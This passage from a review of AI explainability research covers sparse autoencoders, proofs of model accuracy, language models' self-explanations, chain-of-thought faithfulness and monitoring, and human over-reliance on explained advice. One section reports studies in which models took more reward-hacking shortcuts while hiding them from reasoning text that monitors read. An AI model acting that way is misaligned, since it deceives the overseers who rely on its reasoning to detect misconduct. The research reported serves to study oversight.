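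Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. Smith and colleagues trained one detector on the original activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The second scored 0.0018 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. As with Friedman's bracket models, the simplification did little harm until the inputs changed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

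An autoencoder feature that responded to question marks did help Smith and colleagues notice that only the harmless requests in their data included questions. They removed this shortcut before training the final detectors, which probably helped the raw-activation detector too, so the comparison may slightly understate the autoencoders' usefulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such shortcuts about as well. Google DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

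This result concerns one tool and one task, and the detectors predicted whether a request was harmful rather than how the chatbot would respond. It still gives reason to doubt that a general-purpose dictionary of features will reveal what stays constant under a distribution shift.

### Proofs built from an explanation

All these methods give evidence about new inputs but no guarantees. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation to prove how accurate a model is. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

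Each model has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 12, 7, 50, 49, the number 50 therefore gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets nearly all the rest, and the model outputs 50.

The simplest way to prove how accurate a model is is to run it on every input. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but for inputs of four numbers, the number of inputs grows as the fourth power of the number of possible values, and with longer inputs there are soon too many to check. Understanding the model makes the proof shorter. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of 12 and 7 can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. Suppose 50 is the largest number and 49 is the last. If the model is right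 for every such input made from 50, 49 and 12, and for every such input made from 50, 49 and 7, it must also be right for 12, 7, 50, 49. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

An even shorter proof also uses the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. It replaces the exact weights with this simple pattern and assumes the worst case for whatever the pattern leaves out.

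| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the attention weights | about 2²² | 67.5% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof's guarantee drops much further because it assumes the worst case for more of the model's computation. For proofs of similar length, models that fitted the pattern more closely got better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, where the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity.

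These guarantees are stronger than a held-out score because they cover every possible input rather than a sample. But they apply only to average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and those could be the common ones after a distribution shift. The method can handle other distributions if somebody specifies them. It also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which is easy to write for "the largest number" but hard for "an X-ray of a diseased lung".

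The main obstacle to proofs for larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Every simplification leaves small errors that mostly cancel out in practice. Suppose there are 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their total will typically be about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. If the right answer leads by a margin of 20, the errors are almost certainly harmless, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can explain why it can't happen. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. In a network with many layers, the possible errors multiply, and the guaranteed accuracy quickly drops to zero. Even in their one-layer models, some versions of the third proof guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. They suggest researchers may have to accept arguments about what typically happens instead of strict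 proofs.

### Judging explanations by their predictions

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a scientific hypothesis that predicts when the model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. They think the best tests are controlled shifts that leave the supposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could have produced the same outputs. Their example is Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue of similar length, which others found more than four decades later.

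Testing explanations by their predictions on unfamiliar inputs would be a clear improvement, because Friedman's simplified copies would have passed a check on familiar strings but failed this one. However, as Biderman and colleagues accept, a prediction can succeed without understanding. In Li's study, training settings predicted a model's rule better than its attention heads did, and in de Varda's, a simple measure of uncertainty revealed many of the models' errors. A fair test should therefore require an explanation to predict better than such simple methods, on a kind of shift that wasn't used to find it. Huang's mechanism check passes that test on several tasks, while the sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's study failed it.

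Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to study how training produces a model's behaviour, so that they can predict that behaviour, intervene during training and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already predict a language model's average error on its training task from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. They can't yet predict most biases, or how a model will behave on data that differ from its training data.

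Li's bracket models show that training history can help explain behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Eighteen of them followed neither rule on the new strings and instead answered "yes" if the first symbol was an opening bracket. They showed no trace of this pattern on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. Other models had gone through a similar phase earlier in training, so the 18 had probably kept the pattern and learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay kept the pattern.

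Some developers object that they have to deal with harmful behaviour now and can't wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. The developer of a hospital's classifier could save copies at several stages of training and look for behaviours that seem to disappear, but the hospital can't reconstruct those copies if it buys only the finished model.

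## Do a language model's own explanations show what it will do next?

A hospital that buys a finished language model cannot study how training produced it, but its staff can ask the model why it gave an answer. Suppose they use one to sort referral letters, and it labels a letter "urgent". They may get its reasons in two forms:

- A post-hoc self-explanation comes after the answer, when someone asks for it.
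- Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, comes before the answer. Models trained to write a lot of it are known as reasoning models.

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. If it labels a medical letter "urgent" and is then asked why, it produces the explanation through a new computation, based on text that includes the letter and the label. It has learned from human writing how people justify such decisions, so it may mention chest pain because a doctor would, even if the label depended on one clinic's letterhead.

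Reasoning text is more promising because the answer comes after it and can depend on it. But the model still has the letter as input when it writes its answer, so the letterhead can affect the label without appearing in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that test how much the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, so one run is not enough to judge whether its explanations are faithful.

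### Predicting the answers to related questions

Nobody can compare a self-explanation with the whole computation, but it is possible to test what a reader can predict from it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability and test it in four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly.
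2. A language model writes related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. A person works out which answer the explanation implies for each question, and sets aside the questions for which it implies none.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions.

If C is the set of remaining questions, h(x) the person's prediction for question x and f(x) the model's answer, then

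precision = (number of questions in C for which h(x) = f(x)) / (number of questions in C)

If a model's explanation is "All birds can fly," a reader would expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it does, the explanation passes the test even though the answer is wrong, because precision measures only whether a reader can predict the model's answers.

GPT-4's explanations do not always predict its later answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes", explaining that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is.

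The table shows the precision for two tasks, each with two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-3.5, reasoning text | GPT-4, post-hoc | GPT-4, reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about facts | 76.8% | 77.3% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 85.2% | 86.3% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Chen and colleagues expected reasoning text to do better, but found no clear difference. They also found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

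These scores don't show how much the explanations helped, since a reader might have guessed many of the answers without them. In later studies, the reader therefore predicts each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes.

### Results for newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the two-step test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets and included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon resign. For each question, the researchers took a related case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the related case. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

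(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 25%, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about a model that an outsider can't infer from its answer.

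However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died in both versions. Nothing in the principle it cited suggested that sex might matter. In predictions of people's income, however, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did, so concealed social bias did not seem to be the usual problem.

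These questions came from standard datasets, and a model's own words may be less useful for predicting stranger behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviours in reasoning models and found many whose cause was hard to predict even from the reasoning text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used language models as the predictors, and people may gain less from the same explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions.

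| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, but confidence rose sharply. In the same study, when language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. Results from language models acting as predictors may therefore overstate how much explanations would help hospital staff.

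The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. Persuasive details could mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly thought this showed how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

### Planted hints

Researchers can also test whether a model's reasoning mentions something that affected its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B only when given the hint, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

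Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Besides suggesting answers, they ordered the choices in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the hinted ones, but the models gave other reasons for them.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. A study cited in *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. The rates vary with the model and the type of hint, so no single figure describes how often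 reasoning text omits a cause.

Chance also affects these rates. Suppose a model switches to B in 20% of cases with a hint, but would switch in 5% of cases without one because its answers vary between runs. The hint then caused only three-quarters of the switches, and an accurate explanation of the rest would not need to mention it.

Another objection is that planted hints are artificial. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that they exploit weaknesses that will disappear as models improve, so a model that passes may still explain itself badly elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another,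 and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### When a model needs its reasoning text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect reasoning text to be informative for hard tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A model can use a hint such as "the user thinks the answer is B" without writing down intermediate results, so experiments where the reasoning omits such a hint don't show that a model could also carry out a long plan without writing about it.

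OpenAI's experiments support this. *CoT Monitoring* looked for cheating by models working on programming tasks. A language model that read their reasoning detected cheating far better than one that saw only their actions and outputs. The monitoring model could even be weaker than the model it monitored.

The argument covers only tasks that take too many steps for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. Labelling the hospital's referral letters probably isn't such a task, since a letterhead can influence a label in very few steps. Even when a model needs its reasoning text, a person may misunderstand it, because nothing forces the model to use words in their ordinary sense.

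### Forecasting without explaining

A program might learn to extract information from the text even if reading it is unreliable. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained such programs, which they call behaviour forecasters. Given a single prompt and the model's reasoning and answer, a forecaster predicts either how likely the model is to repeat its answer or how much removing each part of the prompt would change that answer.

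To produce the training data, the researchers ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each version with one part removed. The tasks were solving mathematical word problems and logic puzzles, and checking claims against Wikipedia. The researchers then trained each forecaster, which began as a copy of the reasoning model, to predict the results of these runs. They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text but had no such training.

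The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-2B, one of the two reasoning models studied. The scores are rank correlations, so 1 means the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and 0 means they were no better than guessing.

| Forecast | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the prompt mattered | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.653 |
| Whether the answer would recur | 0.224 | 0.267 | 0.740 |

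The forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as the two large models. A forecaster adapted to predict whether a planted hint had changed the answer had a smaller lead, scoring 0.800 to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.768.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text contains information that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for one of their two forecasts, whether an answer would recur. When they retrained the forecaster for their main model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, without the reasoning text, its score on that forecast fell from 0.568 to 0.316. Its score for predicting which parts of the prompt mattered fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the reasoning text added little to what the prompt and the answer provided.

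The hospital might learn from a forecaster that the letterhead probably affected a label. This is useful, and resembles a feature attribution, but it gives the staff no account of how the letterhead matters, so they could not work out what would happen with letters from a new clinic. The forecaster is itself an opaque model, and its accuracy can fall when the data change. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third:

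| New dataset | Recurrence score before further training | After further training on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about Wikipedia | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 |

On the logic puzzles, the forecaster was useless until the researchers gave it examples from the new dataset. Predicting that a model will repeat an answer also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model that relies on the letterhead may mislabel the same letter every time.

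### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

If a model's written reasoning mentions a bad reason, developers may be tempted to penalise that reasoning in training. Google did this by accident, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model learned to take shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, and a penalty for these shortcuts also reached its written reasoning.

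Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

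If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number left out of the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned in it fell from about 89 to about 80, so someone who judged the training by the reasoning text would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the text caused the change. The evidence is only one small run, but *CoT Monitoring* reports a similar effect. Light training against bad reasoning improved the models' behaviour, while heavier training taught them to cheat without revealing it in the text.

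A model's reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises mentions of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models with a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting from its earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A likely reason is that the earlier model would have described an honest attempt, so writing anything else would have increased the penalty.

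Penalties on heat maps can also miss a model's dependence on a feature, but written reasoning is easier to change without changing the model's behaviour, because the answer need not depend on it. If the hospital's staff read in the reasoning that a label depended on the letterhead, they should treat this as a clue but not train the model on the reasoning itself, so that it remains useful for finding the next problem. They could instead retrain the model on letters with swapped letterheads, then swap the letterheads on new letters and count how often the label changes.

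Developers can also reward explanations for being accurate rather than for sounding good. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict the first model's answers to related questions. They told the second model not to assume that those answers would be correct. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions.

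Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of varied behaviours to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models got better at this, and the improvement carried over to prompts from a new source and to planted hints. But the models only had to answer "yes" or "no" about a change someone else had proposed. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

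## Do explanations lead people to trust a model the right amount?

When volunteers read GPT-4's explanations of its answers, they became much more confident in predicting its other answers but hardly more accurate. If hospital staff react to heat maps the same way, they may rely on a classifier more without getting better at deciding when to rely on it. Researchers have run many experiments on this with doctors and members of the public.

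### Trust felt and trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a contract, meaning something a person counts on the model to do, such as diagnose correctly or treat men and women alike. A person trusts the model if she believes it can meet the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can meet the contract.

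Trust is warranted, by their definition, only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a classifier because its software looks polished. The model may well be good, since the company may have had a large budget for both. But she would trust it just as much if it were bad, so her trust is unwarranted even if nothing ever goes wrong. The definition concerns the cause of trust rather than the evidence for it, though the two usually go together in practice because a person who relies on good evidence will trust a bad model less.

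Based on this definition, researchers could test how much trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes with the model's quality, the more of that trust is warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues also describe two ways to gain warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record on test cases, which must resemble the future ones. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the model reasons as it should. An explanation can produce intrinsic trust, but only in someone who understands it and already knows what good reasoning looks like for the task. For example, a patient who can't read X-rays won't gain intrinsic trust from a heat map, however clear it is.

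Most experiments measure what people do with a model's advice, and some also measure how they feel about it. Reliance is calibrated if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and overruling it when it is right is under-reliance.

### Teams of people and models

Early studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the model did so 87% of the time, and people with the model's help reached about 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise their score, even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

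Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME usually supplied the explanation by highlighting influential words.

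On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME's explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception. People shown an explanation did about 5% better when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

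An effect that cancels out on familiar data can do harm after a distribution shift. In this invented example, heat maps make a hospital's doctors more inclined to agree with a classifier:

| | Correct final diagnoses, no heat maps | Correct final diagnoses, heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 95% | 97% |
| Classifier wrong | 60% | 50% |

If the classifier is right for 84% of patients, the doctors' overall accuracy is 89.4% without heat maps and 89.5% with them. At another hospital, where the classifier is right for only 60%, doctors with the same habits would score 81.0% without heat maps and 78.2% with them.

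To discourage blind agreement, Bansal and colleagues also tested adaptive explanations, which highlighted evidence for both the model's answer and the other answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Doctors and biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial testing whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and others with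 ratings from a model the researchers had biased on purpose.

Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and another that overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps whenever a model rated a diagnosis at 50 or more out of 100. For the model biased by age, the maps highlighted features such as bone density instead of the lungs, which was a visible sign of the problem.

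Without any model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed this, in percentage points.

| | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps seemed to recover about two points of the loss, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps were clearly not an adequate safeguard, though they may have helped somewhat. Each clinician also saw only three cases with a biased model, which gave them little opportunity to notice a pattern.

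Smaller medical studies have also found that most of the effect comes from the model's advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

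In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. A model's suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. A hospital therefore can't find out whether explanations such as heat maps work by asking its staff if they find them useful.

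### Knowing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured people's ability to predict a model's output separately from their ability to judge it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. Both groups saw the same flats and the same outputs, but only one group could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and in some versions included six more features.

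In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. But on ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than participants who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature version, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it didn't account for the odd combination of rooms. Participants who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. Knowing what the model would do had not helped people see that it was wrong, even though the formula contained the reason for the error.

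Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual flat. The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned for participants who got no warning but essentially disappeared for those who were told that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that a second program could detect unusual inputs and alert the user. Such a program would have to pick out the differences that matter, and it may not flag a missing metal tag as unusual.

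### What the combined evidence shows

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had a model's advice with explanations did better on average than people with no help. In studies that compared explained advice with advice alone (7,706 participants), the explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for example from selective reporting, tended to find larger gains, so the true average may be even smaller.

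Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar examples, which suggests that switching between them won't reliably solve the problem. An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews.

### Trust in an unfair model

Explanations can also lower trust, and sometimes they should. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, explanations of a model that recommended whether to approve loans. The model used five features, including sex, and favoured men. Each participant saw seven decisions, including those for a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different results.

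The researchers first compared six ways of displaying the explanations, including LIME and SHAP charts. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). The analysis suggests that they trusted it less because they noticed its bias. Understanding had no significant effect on trust once the researchers took perceived bias into account.

Three further experiments changed one thing at a time. The effect sizes below are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

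| Change | Effect on perceived bias | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stating each feature's effect explicitly | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Changing only the display, to make the bias less obvious | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second experiment resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. Trust rose when the model became fairer, so at least some of the trust was warranted. The third experiment shows that a company could get nearly half of that increase by redesigning the chart without changing the model. People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them one. This difference was 1.26 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of making the model fairer, but the researchers didn't vary these views experimentally.

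The model's bias was easy to recognise in this study because the explanations listed sex as a feature. If the model had used career gaps as a stand-in for sex, people might have understood the charts equally well and trusted the model more.

### Showing people where a model is uncertain

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a display that combines local and global explanations. The display maps a whole dataset of handwritten digits. Each point is an image, and the colours show where the model is uncertain or easy to fool. Examples of images that the model classified with high or low certainty appear beside the map. Of the 196 participants, 100 saw such maps along with accuracy figures, and 96 saw only the figures.

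People who saw the maps trusted a model with few uncertain points more than one with many. The researchers wanted this result, since they had trained the second model without a standard safeguard against overfitting. But people given only accuracy figures also picked the better of two models, preferring one that scored 95% and 90% on two sets of data to one that scored 99% and 80%. The maps did not make people significantly more satisfied or more trusting than the figures did. Newen and colleagues describe a difference in mistrust as significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

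When the researchers asked people what had decided their trust, 36 cited the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 cited the example images. Counting points works only if the worse model is uncertain about more of them. A classifier that relies on metal tags could be confident about every image at a hospital without tags, so its map would look reassuring.

### Why people over-rely on explained advice

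Explanations probably lead to over-reliance partly because people take them as a sign of competence, whatever they contain. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explains a model's advice in conversation. Its analysis suggests that explanations increased over-reliance partly because people felt they understood the system and trusted it more. People with more trust were more likely to switch to the system's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the system was wrong, and they were no more accurate overall.

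People may also mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the law school questions, so one of them wrote the explanations, including an argument for each wrong option. These arguments had nothing to do with how the model had chosen its answer. When the model chose a wrong option, participants read a good argument for it, and they made more mistakes than people who saw only the model's confidence. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw phrases highlighted by a researcher found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

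A third reason is that checking an explanation takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage to check the model's explanation might as well answer the question herself, or skip the reading and accept the model's answer.

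### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the real one, and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, but not in small and medium ones. Solving such a large maze alone takes a long time, while checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker. In other studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when participants could earn more money for correct answers. Inability to do better is therefore not the only reason people over-rely on a model.

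Unlike heat maps, these explanations let people check the answer directly. A route with no walls in its way proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. The explanation didn't have to be faithful to the AI's computation, and it couldn't have been, because the AI was simulated and had no real computation to describe. A heat map that highlights the lungs may show what the classifier used, but a doctor still has to diagnose the patient to know whether the output is right.

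This kind of checking also works on unfamiliar cases. Someone can check a route through a new type of maze even if the AI usually fails on that type. Similarly, when a classifier outlines a suspected fracture, a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether the bone is broken. But no explanation lets a doctor confirm in advance that a patient will return to hospital within a year.

Another option is to make people think harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment that tried this with measures such as making people wait before they saw the explanation. The measures reduced over-reliance, but people also followed the model less often when it was right.

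### Trust after the data change

Most of these experiments used familiar kinds of cases, and some left out the model's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only where the model's advice was correct. Such a study can show that explanations reduce under-reliance, but it can't detect over-reliance.

Other studies measure only whether people trust the model more. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) object that researchers who aim for higher trust may end up misleading users. They recommend comparing how well people do a task with and without the explanation, and studying trust only over long periods of real use. Short experiments leave out much of what shapes trust at work. A radiologist who uses a classifier for a year will learn how many of its diagnoses were wrong, while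 participants in the maze studies got no feedback once the main task began.

Feedback on how a model performs in one place can mislead people about how it will perform in another. A doctor who has seen the classifier do well for a year at the first hospital has good reason to trust it there, and may trust it just as much when she moves to the second. Few of the experiments measured what happens to trust after such a change. The experiments with unusual flats came closest, since participants saw those flats after a series of ordinary ones, but each included only one or two unusual flats.

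Researchers could adapt Jacovi and colleagues' three-step test to study whether explanations lead people to trust a model the right amount. They could have doctors work with a classifier and its explanations, switch to patients from a hospital where the classifier is much less accurate, and see whether the doctors begin to overrule it. A comparison group without explanations would show whether explanations helped doctors notice the drop in accuracy sooner or kept them trusting the classifier for longer.

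## Do readable models or testing give better grounds for trust?

Heat maps may not help a doctor notice a classifier's mistakes at a new hospital. The hospital could instead use a readable model, whose whole computation a person can follow, or accept an opaque model and test it thoroughly, as drug companies test a new medicine.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

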